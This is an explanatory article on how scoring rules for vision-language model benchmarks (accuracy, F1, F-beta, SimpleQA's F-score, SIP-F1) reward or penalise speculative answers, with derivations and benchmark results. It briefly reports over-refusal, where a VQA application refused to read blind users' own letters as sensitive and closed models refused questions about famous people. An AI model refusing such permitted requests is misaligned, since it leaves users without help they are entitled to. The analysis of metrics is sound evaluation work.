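# Scoring rules that penalise speculative answers from vision-language models

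## Wrong answers, omissions and abstentions in visual question answering

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. People use VLMs to interpret charts and scans and to describe photographs to those who cannot see them. Developers compare the models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and every benchmark needs a scoring rule to turn each reply into a number. The simplest rule gives a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Other rules also deduct points for wrong answers, to encourage models to leave out what they cannot support. Some build on the F1 score, a standard measure for answers with several parts, and others deduct a fixed number of points per error.

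In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) graded a VLM's replies to questions from blind and low-vision people. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 participants used a phone application that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked 626 questions about their own photographs, and the researchers graded the replies to the 549 they judged answerable from the photograph. To explain their grading, the researchers used the example of a photograph of a large wave with boats in front of it and the question "What color is the wave?"

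| Grade | Sample reply about the wave | Share of the 549 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Deep blue and white, with beige boats in the foreground | 56.6% |
| Partially correct | Mostly blue and white | 6.4% |
| Partially incorrect | Turquoise and grey | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | Red and green | 14.4% |
| Abstained | Sorry, I can't tell the colour from this image | 10.8% |

(In the remaining 4% of cases the reply ignored the question or the connection to the model failed.)

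The two middle grades, partially correct and partially incorrect, differ in whether the reply contains anything false, which matters for scoring. A partially correct reply leaves something out but contains nothing false. For example, it might name some of the colours of a shirt and miss others. Each missing colour is an omission, meaning a correct answer or option that the model did not give. A partially incorrect reply mixes true content with false. Abstention is declining to answer a whole question, for example with "I don't know". Users can easily see that a model has abstained, but they may not notice an omission in a reply that looks complete.

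### What "hallucination" covers

Researchers usually call false or unfounded content in a reply a hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines it for VLMs as text inconsistent with the image or with established world knowledge. In practice the word covers several faults that require different checks.

The most obvious kind of wrong answer contradicts the image. In one of the survey's examples, a model describes apples as peaches, a mistake that anyone who can see the picture can catch.

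An answer can also go beyond the image without contradicting it. Suppose the reply about the wave adds that the photograph comes from Hawaii. Nothing in a picture of water and boats confirms or refutes that. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) recruited annotators to mark hallucinated passages in 20,000 replies, some written by models and some by people imitating model errors. They told the annotators to mark any factual claim they could not verify from the image, but to leave hedged wording such as "it looks like" unmarked. Under that instruction, the remark about Hawaii counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

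A model can also recognise an object correctly and still state a wrong fact about it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, describe a model that was shown a picture of a pale tussock moth and said the insect lives on the East Coast of North America. The species is native to Asia and Europe. The model answered yes when asked separately whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth. To separate such errors from failures of recognition, Vo and colleagues checked, for every question, whether the model accepted the object's true name and rejected three false ones. They then asked the factual question again with the name included. Across four open VLMs, the model recognised the object but still got the fact wrong after being given the name in 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals. Failure to recognise the object accounted for 6% to 26% of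 them. The questions were hard because the researchers had removed every one that any of the four models could answer from a blank white picture. The shares are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do show that better vision alone would leave many errors in place.

Researchers do not agree on where to draw the lines between these faults. Chen and colleagues classify a model's mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids as an error of world knowledge, while Vo and colleagues' procedure would treat it as a failure of recognition. *HalluScope* (2026) counts an error as one of perception if a checker can verify it by looking at the image, and as one of knowledge, logic or arithmetic if verifying it takes more than looking.

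None of these labels quite describes guessing. A speculative answer is an answer, or part of one, that a model gives without enough support from the image or its own knowledge, and it may be right or wrong. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) asked seven models which of four things was visible in an image, but attached no image. Four models chose a person's arm, one chose a purple and white striped wall, and one chose a building. The seventh named a red and white striped wall, which was not among the options. If the missing image did show an arm, four models would have received full marks without seeing it.

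Some guesses are right by luck, but the wording of a question also often gives the answer away. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran four leading models on six widely used benchmarks without the images and found that the models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found that for 46% of the questions in their own test material, at least one of five commercial models could answer correctly with no image. A scorer who compares replies with an answer key gives all these correct answers full credit.

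### Counting what is right, wrong and missing

When a question has several right answers, a single mark for the whole reply doesn't show which right answers a model missed or which wrong ones it chose. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about microscope images of surfaces and materials, each with six options, A to F, of which more than one can be right. If the right options are A and B and a model selects A, C and D, it has found one right answer, missed the other and added two wrong ones.

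Option A is a true positive (TP), a correct item that the model gave. Options C and D are false positives (FP), wrong items that it gave. Option B is a false negative (FN), a correct item left out, which makes it an omission in the sense above. The model was right to leave E and F alone, but the measures that follow take no account of that. Precision is the share of the given items that are correct:

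precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33

Recall is the share of the correct items that the model gave:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure when they lie far apart. In terms of the counts it comes to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.40

The harmonic mean matters most when precision and recall differ widely. With a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18. However, the counts don't reflect why the model selected an answer. If it guessed A and A is correct, A is still a true positive, so only wrong guesses add to the false positives.

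Graders can also score omissions and errors separately in free-text answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes an image benchmark of about 1,500 questions, for which people listed the essential facts that a good answer to each question must contain. An automated judge then decided whether the reply included those facts and, separately, whether it avoided contradicting them, common knowledge or the image. One question showed a Mexican locomotive and asked what it was and when it was introduced. The reply named the locomotive correctly but gave 1939 for the model line and 1945 for the unit itself, whereas the list had 1949. It therefore covered one of the two essential facts and also contained a contradiction.

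Keeping the accounts apart brought out a difference between models that a single score nearly erased. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its replies and passed on essential facts in 59.9%. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 57.3% and 68.4%, so it left out less and got more wrong. On the combined measure, which required a reply to pass both tests, the two models stood at 44.1% and 46.1%. (Cheng and colleagues call the test for essential facts "Coverage". In work on abstention that word means the share of questions a model answers.)

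### Why plain accuracy rewards a guess

Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how likely it is to be right. Its confidence is its estimate of that likelihood. Researchers take this estimate from the model's internal probabilities or prompt it for a figure. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. Of every hundred answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about eighty are right. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

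A model with a usable confidence score can abstain by declining to answer whenever the score falls below a set cut-off. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) tested this on the VQA models of the time in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*. The best models answered more than 70% of the questions in a standard test correctly. But when errors had to stay at 1% of the answers given, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions, because their confidence scores were poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

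Plain accuracy gives a model no reason to decline at all. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and a blank scores 0 too. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

and its expected score from abstaining is 0. Answering wins whenever *p* is above zero, however small it is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday: any date has about a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and "I don't know" has none. On picture questions with four options, blind choice earns about 250 points per thousand questions.

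The same page compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without images. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, which does not penalise its 49 additional points of error. The models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of guessing, but it does show that accuracy captures little of the difference between them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this kind of grading helps hallucination persist.

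The same calculation applies to the diary study, in which the application abstained on 59 of the 549 questions. If it had guessed at all 59 and been right on ten, its rate of fully correct replies would have risen from 56.6% to 58.5%, and its users would have received 49 more false answers.

### When a false answer is worse than none

False answers do those users the most harm. Whitehead and colleagues point out that a person with a visual impairment probably has no way of verifying what a VQA system reports, and may act on it. One participant in the diary study asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The application replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby saw the mould. If the application had declined to answer, the participant would have known to ask someone. Other errors were harder to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 100 mg instead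 of 200 mg. Among 156 requests to read text or graphics, 54 replies (34.6%) contained something false.

Users' impressions are a weak safeguard against wrong answers, because an error that nobody notices would not lower their ratings. Participants rated the application's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that the low ratings typically followed errors that people had caught immediately, by acting on the information or by asking a sighted person.

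Blind users are also more likely to ask questions that invite a false answer. *VIABench* (2026) notes that people who cannot see a scene often ask about things that are not in it, and that a model may go along with the question and describe something that contradicts the picture. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) tested models on such questions, using videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed. Phi-3.5-Vision-Instruct, for example, scored 61.4% on descriptive questions and 10.2% on questions that the video could not answer.

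Abstaining also has drawbacks. In the diary study, most refusals to read text occurred because the model treated the content as sensitive, and some participants could not get their own letters read to them. When text was illegible, the model gave a confident reading instead of abstaining. A scoring rule that did not penalise abstaining would have rewarded these refusals along with any sensible caution.

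OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues report it, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no amounts. In their comparison, an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Anyone who writes a penalty into a score has to decide how many omissions or abstentions equal one false answer.

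## How precision, recall and F1 treat a guess

A guessed item can raise recall but never lower it, so a model that lists as many items as it can does well on recall, however many are wrong. Precision instead favours a model that gives only its highest-confidence item.

In image captioning, the weakness of precision is that a model can improve its score just by writing less. CHAIR, a common measure of hallucination in captions, is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, which is one minus precision. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares captions from five VLMs under two similar instructions. Given "Generate a short caption of the image", MultiModal-GPT wrote about 12 words on average, and 11.1% of the objects it mentioned were absent. Given "Provide a brief description of the given image", it wrote about 46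 words, and the share rose to 18.2%.

F1 reduces both problems, but guessing can still raise the score.

### The cost of a wrong option

The formula for F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), gives false positives and omissions the same weight, so one more of either lowers the score equally if the number of true positives stays the same. But a model that leaves out a right option also loses a true positive, so an omission lowers the score more than a wrong item does. The table shows this for a question with six options, of which A and B are right.

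| Options selected | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All six | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

Adding a wrong option to the perfect answer lowers F1 by 0.20, while leaving out a right one lowers it by 0.33. Selecting four options, two of them wrong, scores 0.67, the same as selecting only A, which is correct. A model that has high confidence in A but not in B, C or D therefore risks little by selecting all four.

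A model with no information about the question gets its highest expected F1 by selecting every option. Its expected F1 is 0.22 if it picks one option at random, 0.33 if it picks two, 0.44 if it picks four and 0.50 if it picks all six. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general result that a system assigning the same probability to every item maximises expected F1 by accepting all of them, however rare the correct ones are.

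### Always saying "yes" on POPE

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable alternative to CHAIR. It uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The researchers took 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of labelled images, and wrote six questions about each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent objects. The test has three versions with different absent objects. They are chosen at random in one version, are common across the collection in another, and often appear alongside the objects in the picture in the "adversarial" version.

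Their main measure was F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. A "yes" about an absent object is a false positive, and a "no" about a present one is a false negative. A correct "no" doesn't enter the formula at all. If a model says "yes" to all 3,000 questions, it has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives:

F1 = 3,000 / (3,000 + 1,500) = 0.67

When half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that always says "yes" and a model that always says "no" are each right half the time without using the picture. The model that always says "no" has an F1 of zero.

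Some of the models of 2023 came very close to always saying "yes". In the version with common objects, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question, for an accuracy of 50.00% and an F1 of 66.67%. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl said "yes" to 97% and 99% of the questions and scored 67.72% and 66.79%. A reader who saw only these F1 scores might take them for the work of mediocre but functioning models. For this reason Li and colleagues also reported the share of "yes" answers, which for an accurate model should be about half, because half the objects are present. (A share near half doesn't prove that a model is accurate, since tossing a coin would produce it too.)

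The high floor also makes good and bad models look more alike. In the adversarial version, MiniGPT-4 answered 66.6% of the questions correctly and LLaVA 50.8%, a gap of almost 16 points. Their F1 scores were 71.4% and 67.0%, a gap of just over four points.

Researchers still use POPE, and some papers, such as *Generate, but Verify* (2025), report its results as F1. The F1 score for always answering "yes" depends on the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a test set of 9,000 questions, with one present and three absent objects per image. Always answering "yes" on that set would give an F1 of only 0.40.

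### F-beta

F-beta is a version of F1 that can give precision and recall different weights:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

Fβ equals F1 when β = 1, favours precision when β is below 1, and favours recall when β is above 1. At β = 0.5, an omission has a quarter of the weight of a false positive in the denominator. On the six-option question, selecting A, B, C and D scores 0.56 instead of 0.67, and selecting A alone scores 0.83. The score for always answering "yes" on POPE also drops to 0.56.

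A lower β penalises wrong answers more heavily. How much caution this produces depends on the answering threshold, the probability of being right above which answering raises the expected score.

### The answering threshold

The threshold is easiest to derive for a score pooled over a test set, meaning that the scorer adds up the counts from all questions before applying the formula. Let *K* be the number of correct items in the whole answer key and *G* the number of items the model gave. Then *K* = TP + FN and *G* = TP + FP, and the formula becomes

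F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / (*G* + β²*K*)

Suppose the model is considering one more item, which has probability *p* of being right. Giving the item increases *G* by one whether it is right or wrong, and it increases TP by *p* on average. *K* depends only on the answer key. The expected score therefore rises if

(TP + *p*) / (*G* + β²*K* + 1) > TP / (*G* + β²*K*)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

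*p* > TP / (*G* + β²*K*) = F / (1 + β²)

where F is the model's current F-beta score. For F1, β² is 1 and the threshold is F/2.

F changes as the model gives more answers. The best strategy is to start with the most probable answers and stop when the next one falls below the threshold. F is then at its maximum, so the F that sets the threshold is the best score the model can achieve. Suppose a model has 500 candidate answers in five groups of 100, with confidence of 90%, 60%, 40%, 30% and 10%. If it is well calibrated, 230 of them are right. Suppose also that the key contains no other correct answers.

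| Groups the model gives | F1 | F-beta with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% only | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 90% and 60% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Down to 40% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Down to 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.52 |

F1 peaks at 0.72, so the threshold is 0.36, between the 30% and 40% groups. With β = 0.5, the peak is 0.73 and the threshold is 0.73/1.25 = 0.58, so the 40% group is no longer worth giving.

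*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) showed that, if the true probabilities are known, accepting everything above a single probability cut-off can achieve the best possible F-beta. Lipton and colleagues later proved the F/2 rule for systems whose probabilities are calibrated. An overconfident model that applied this rule to its own estimates would guess even more often than it would with calibrated probabilities.

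The threshold that maximises F1 is half the model's best achievable F1, so it is at most 50%, which only a perfect model would reach. To maximise F1 on POPE, a model whose best F1 is 0.78 should say "yes" to any object with at least a 39% chance of being there, whereas the threshold that maximises accuracy is 50%.

The threshold also falls as the model gets worse. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, a guess raises the expected score when its chance of being right is above 40%. If the best is 0.2, the chance only has to be above 10%. The worse the model, the more speculative the guesses that F1 rewards, which is the reverse of what a user would want. Lipton and colleagues point out that whether to accept an item depends on the rest of the batch. In their example, an item with a 10% chance of being right is worth accepting if it is the most probable item in its batch. In a large batch where every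 other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 0.67, so the same item would need a probability above 33%.

Lowering β raises the threshold F/(1 + β²) towards F, but for any β above zero the threshold stays below F. It also stays below the precision of the model's answers, because it equals TP/(*G* + β²*K*), which is always smaller than TP/*G*. A developer who wants a model to answer only when it is 90% sure cannot get that from any F-beta unless more than 90% of the model's answers are already right. A model that cannot tell right items from wrong ones still does best by giving all of them at any β.

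### The SimpleQA F-score

Many factual questions have one right answer and leave the model free to abstain. For these, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced a score that later VQA benchmarks copied. They built it for the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the text-only test mentioned earlier. An automated grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and one over the questions the model attempted. With *c* correct replies, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions not attempted, it comes to

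F-score = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

F1 here is pooled over the test set. An abstention counts as a false negative because it leaves out the right answer. A wrong answer counts as a false negative for the same reason, and also as a false positive. Guessing is again better than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds F/2, where F is the pooled F1 score.

That double weight is a mild penalty in practice. A model that gets 300 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and abstains on the other 500, has an F-score of 600/1,500, or 0.40, and a threshold of 20%. If it answered those 500 with a 25% chance of being right each time, it would gain 125 right answers and 375 wrong ones. Its F-score would rise to 0.425, even though its accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 60% to 42.5%. With a 20% chance of being right, guessing would leave the score unchanged.

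Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem, prove in an appendix that the F-score gives a model reason to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure. This is correct but understates the weakness, because 50% is the upper limit of the threshold. The best F-score in their comparison was 44.8%, for OpenAI's o1-preview, which gives a threshold of about 22%. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.6%, and a model at that level would raise its score by guessing even with a 5% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues note that deducting a set amount for each wrong answer would fix this, although someone has to choose the amount somewhat arbitrarily.

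### The same score for questions about images

Other benchmarks soon adopted the score. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) used it for text questions in Chinese, and *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to images, with 2,025 factual questions in Chinese and English. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 3,500 questions in which a model must name what a picture shows, such as a species, a landmark or a logo. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

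| Model | Benchmark | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-vision-pro-128k | SimpleVQA | 39.7 | 39.5 | 20.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SimpleVQA | 43.2 | 51.7 | 5.1 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | WorldVQA | 24.5 | 59.2 | 16.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | WorldVQA | 28.0 | 66.6 | 5.4 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | WorldVQA | 47.4 | 52.0 | 0.6 | 47.5 |

The two SimpleVQA models have the same F-score, 44.3%, but Qwen attempted 15.7 percentage points more of the questions than Doubao. It got 3.5 points more right and 12.2 points more wrong. It was therefore right on 22% of the extra attempts, which is half the F-score, as the threshold formula predicts for a tie. At this F-score, one additional right answer offsets three and a half additional wrong ones, which is a poor trade-off for a blind user who cannot check the replies.

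The two GPT models on WorldVQA show the same effect. GPT-5.1 was right on 29.3% of the questions it attempted and GPT-5.2 on 29.5%. GPT-5.2 abstained less and answered 7.4 percentage points more of the questions wrongly, but its F-score was two points higher. Zhou and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as answering only when certain, but it attempted 84% of the questions and got most of those wrong. They also describe the F-score as penalising "over-aggressive guessing", but for GPT-5.1 it penalises only guesses with less than a 13% chance of being right.

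(Zhou and colleagues' text says that the F-score combines precision with the share of questions attempted. Their published figures fit Wei and colleagues' formula instead. Combining Gemini 3 Pro's precision with its attempt rate would have given about 64%, not 47.5%.)

The penalty also applies to some true answers. On WorldVQA, calling a Bichon Frise a dog counts as incorrect because the question requires the breed. This rule stops models from scoring with safe generalities, but a true but vague answer then lowers the score more than giving no answer. Refusals can also distort the score. Zhou and colleagues left questions about famous people out of the overall results because closed models often refused them on privacy grounds, whether or not they could identify the person.

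Gemini 3 Pro had the highest F-score on WorldVQA when the benchmark appeared in January 2026, and newer models have since scored higher. In July, Moonshot AI, whose researchers built WorldVQA and which makes the Kimi models, listed results on a variant called WorldVQA ForceAnswer (Kimi, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%. The name suggests that models must answer every question, in which case the F-score equals plain accuracy. On the English questions of SimpleVQA, the models compared in *Vero* (2026) scored between 30.8% and 53.9%.

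Other researchers who use these benchmarks often drop even the F-score's mild penalty. Zhou and colleagues themselves made accuracy their main measure and the F-score a secondary one. *ReVision* (2026) uses WorldVQA's official grader, which separates wrong answers from abstentions, but gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) likewise uses a grader to judge whether replies to WorldVQA and SimpleVQA are correct.

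### Pooling counts or averaging scores

The F/2 threshold holds when F1 is computed from counts pooled over the test set, which researchers call micro-averaging. A scorer can instead compute F1 for each question and average the results, which changes when a guess raises the expected score.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with six options, of which two are right. A model can identify both right options on 80 questions but can't identify either on the other 20. It can leave those 20 blank or select all six options on each.

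| What the model does on the 20 questions | Pooled F1 | Average F1 per question |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them blank | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Selects all six options | 0.83 | 0.90 |

With pooled counts, leaving the 20 questions blank scores higher than selecting every option. The best score is 0.89, so selecting an option helps only if it has at least a 44% chance of being right, and each option on these questions has a 33% chance. With scores averaged across questions, selecting every option is better, because it earns 0.50 on each of the 20 questions while a blank earns the minimum of zero. The 80 wrong selections don't lower the scores on other questions. SIP-F1, the score used with SPM-Bench, counters this by multiplying the false positives by a penalty factor and capping the score of every imperfect answer.

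Scorers can also average over labels instead of questions. Lipton and colleagues studied this for a system that tags medical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. They found that when the system loses the information it needs to recognise a rare term, frequently attaching that term to articles maximises the average F1. The false positives affect only that term's F1, whereas under pooling they would count against the score for the whole collection.

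Averaging F1 over questions removes the penalty for wrong guesses when each question has one right answer and the model may give at most one answer. F1 for a single question is then 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong or missing, so the average equals accuracy. The model with a pooled F-score of 0.40 on 1,000 questions has an average F1 of 0.30, and any correct guess would raise it.

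## The SIP-F1 score and the guesses it still rewards

When a scorer averages F1 over questions, a model can select all six options without any evidence and still earn 0.50 on a question with two right answers. Xiao and colleagues present the Strict Imperfection Penalty F1 (SIP-F1), which they designed for SPM-Bench, as a way to penalise speculative answers. It gives this strategy almost no credit, and on most questions it removes the benefit of selecting many options. However, its published formula gives a blank and a completely wrong answer the same score and, when the number of correct options is known, rewards some guesses that plain F1 would not.

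### How the score is calculated

An answer that matches the key exactly scores 1. For any other answer, the scorer calculates a modified F1 and multiplies it by a factor λ (lambda), which Xiao and colleagues set at 0.6. The modification is in the precision, where every false positive counts γ (gamma) times:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + γFP)

They set γ at 6. Recall is unchanged, and the modified F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

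Suppose the correct options are A and B, and a model selects A, B and C. Its recall is 1, because it found both correct options. Its weighted precision is 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25, because the single wrong option counts as six. The harmonic mean of 1 and 0.25 is 0.40, and multiplying by 0.6 gives a final score of 0.24. Plain F1 would score the same answer at 0.80.

The modified F1 has a simpler form. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and here the reciprocals are (TP + γFP)/TP and (TP + FN)/TP. Adding them and dividing gives

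modified F1 = 2TP / (2TP + γFP + FN)

This is the ordinary F1 formula with the false positives multiplied by γ. An omission still counts once.

The factor λ acts as a cap, since no imperfect answer can reach 0.6. It also limits the average over a benchmark. A model that matches the key exactly on 79.3% of the questions can average at most 0.793 + 0.6 × 0.207 = 0.917. (Xiao and colleagues list a model with that share of exact matches at 0.936, which the published formula cannot produce.)

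### Exact match, partial credit and F1

Xiao and colleagues compare SIP-F1 with three other ways of scoring the same answers. Exact match gives 1 if the model selects exactly the right options and 0 otherwise. Their version of partial credit gives the share of the right options that the model found, or 0 if it selected any wrong option. The third is plain F1. The table shows the scores when the right options are A and B. The rows where the model selects A and C or all six options are calculated from the formulas, and the others are the paper's examples.

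| Options selected | Exact match | Partial credit | F1 | SIP-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| All six | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They object to exact match because it scores a partly right answer the same as a completely wrong one. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) give an example in *SATA-BENCH*, which tested 27 models on 1,604 text-only questions with at least two right options each. Llama 3.1 70B matched the key exactly on only 17.9% of them, against 41.8% for OpenAI's o3, yet its precision was slightly higher, at 89.6% against 87.5%. It failed mainly by selecting too few options, on average 1.1 fewer than the key contained. The exact-match scores alone don't show that Llama rarely chose a wrong option.

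Partial credit does show this difference, and it gives nothing for a lucky guess mixed with an error. But it gives "A, B and C" the same zero as "C and D", even though "A, B and C" includes every correct option.

Xiao and colleagues consider F1 too generous both to incomplete answers and to answers with errors. They wanted a perfect answer to score well above all others, and a cautious answer to score above one with errors. They argue that a false reading in microscopy can send research in the wrong direction. In one of their examples, a model confidently mistakes a Friedel oscillation, a ripple in electron density, for a chemical bond, which could lead to a wrong structural model.

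They label the first four answers they compare "perfect", "conservative", "aggressive" and "gambling". SIP-F1 ranks them in that order, while F1 puts the aggressive answer second and ties the conservative and gambling ones.

Only two of the 27 models that Xu and colleagues tested selected more options on average than the key contained, and both exceeded it by less than 0.2 of an option per question. Xu and colleagues suspect that models select too few options because developers mostly train and test them on questions with one right answer. Penalising long lists therefore guards more against models that might learn to select extra options for a higher score than against a habit these models already had.

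Examiners have faced the same choice of scoring rule for decades, and it has a large effect on marks. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) applied 40 published scoring methods to the same 1,931 student answers, and the average mark for a question ranged from 0.50 to 0.98. We therefore learn little by comparing a model's SIP-F1 with another benchmark's F1 or exact-match score.

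### The same ranking as F-beta

The modified F1 inside SIP-F1 looks new, but it puts imperfect answers in the same order as F-beta does for a suitable β. Setting β² = 1/γ in the formula for F-beta and multiplying the top and bottom by γ gives

F-beta = (γ + 1)TP / ((γ + 1)TP + γFP + FN)

The only difference from the modified F1 is that TP is multiplied by γ + 1 instead of 2. Let *x* stand for TP / (γFP + FN), the number of true positives per unit of weighted error. Dividing the top and bottom of each formula by the weighted error turns them into

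F-beta = (γ + 1)*x* / ((γ + 1)*x* + 1)

modified F1 = 2*x* / (2*x* + 1)

Both rise with *x*, so of two imperfect answers to a question, the one with the higher *x* scores higher on both. Multiplying by λ doesn't change the order, because it lowers every imperfect score by the same proportion. With γ at 6, the matching β is about 0.41.

F-beta and SIP-F1 differ in the size of the gaps between scores. For the key A and B, F-beta with β² = 1/6 gives 0.88 to A alone, 0.70 to A, B and C, and 0.54 to A, B, C and D, while SIP-F1 gives 0.40, 0.24 and 0.15. This difference doesn't matter for ranking finished answers, but it does matter when a model has to decide whether to add an uncertain option, because that decision depends on how much the score would rise if the option is right and fall if it is wrong.

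Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out that if two systems have the same weighted error, F-beta favours the one that gave more positive answers, whether or not they were right. Plain F1 therefore scores A, B and C above A alone, although each answer is one error away from perfect. Setting γ at 6 reverses the order because the false positive now counts as six errors. But the score still depends on a ratio, so enough true positives can make up for the false one.

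### When a wrong option beats a cautious answer

Xiao and colleagues chose λ and γ after a pilot study so that any answer containing a wrong option would score below the most cautious partly right answer with no errors. They state that this holds even when the answer with the error includes every right option.

This can be checked for any number of right options. Call that number *n*. The most cautious partial answer is a single right option, with one true positive and *n* − 1 omissions. Its modified F1 is

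2 / (2 + *n* − 1) = 2 / (*n* + 1)

The best answer that contains an error has all *n* right options and one wrong one. Its modified F1 is

2*n* / (2*n* + γ)

The cautious answer scores higher if 2 / (*n* + 1) is greater than 2*n* / (2*n* + γ). Cross-multiplying gives 2*n* + γ > *n*² + *n*, which simplifies to

γ > *n*(*n* − 1)

With two right options, any γ above 2 is enough, but the required penalty grows quickly as the number of right options increases. The table gives the scores at the published settings.

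| Right options in the key | One right option only | All right options plus one wrong | γ needed for the cautious answer to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | above 2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | above 6 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.34 | above 12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | above 20 |

The claim is true for two right options, fails narrowly for three, where the answers tie, and is wrong for four or five. Keys with three right options are part of the benchmark. Of the four sample questions that Xiao and colleagues print, two have three right options, one has two and one has a single right option. (With a single right option the claim has nothing to compare, because the only answer short of it that contains no error is a blank.)

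The tie appears in their sensitivity analysis. They recalculated the score for λ from 0.3 to 0.8 and γ from 1 to 10, using answer keys with one to three correct options. These are some of their results at λ = 0.6.

| γ | Two right options, both selected plus one wrong | Three right options, all selected plus one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
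| 8 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| *One right option only, at any γ* | *0.40* | *0.30* |

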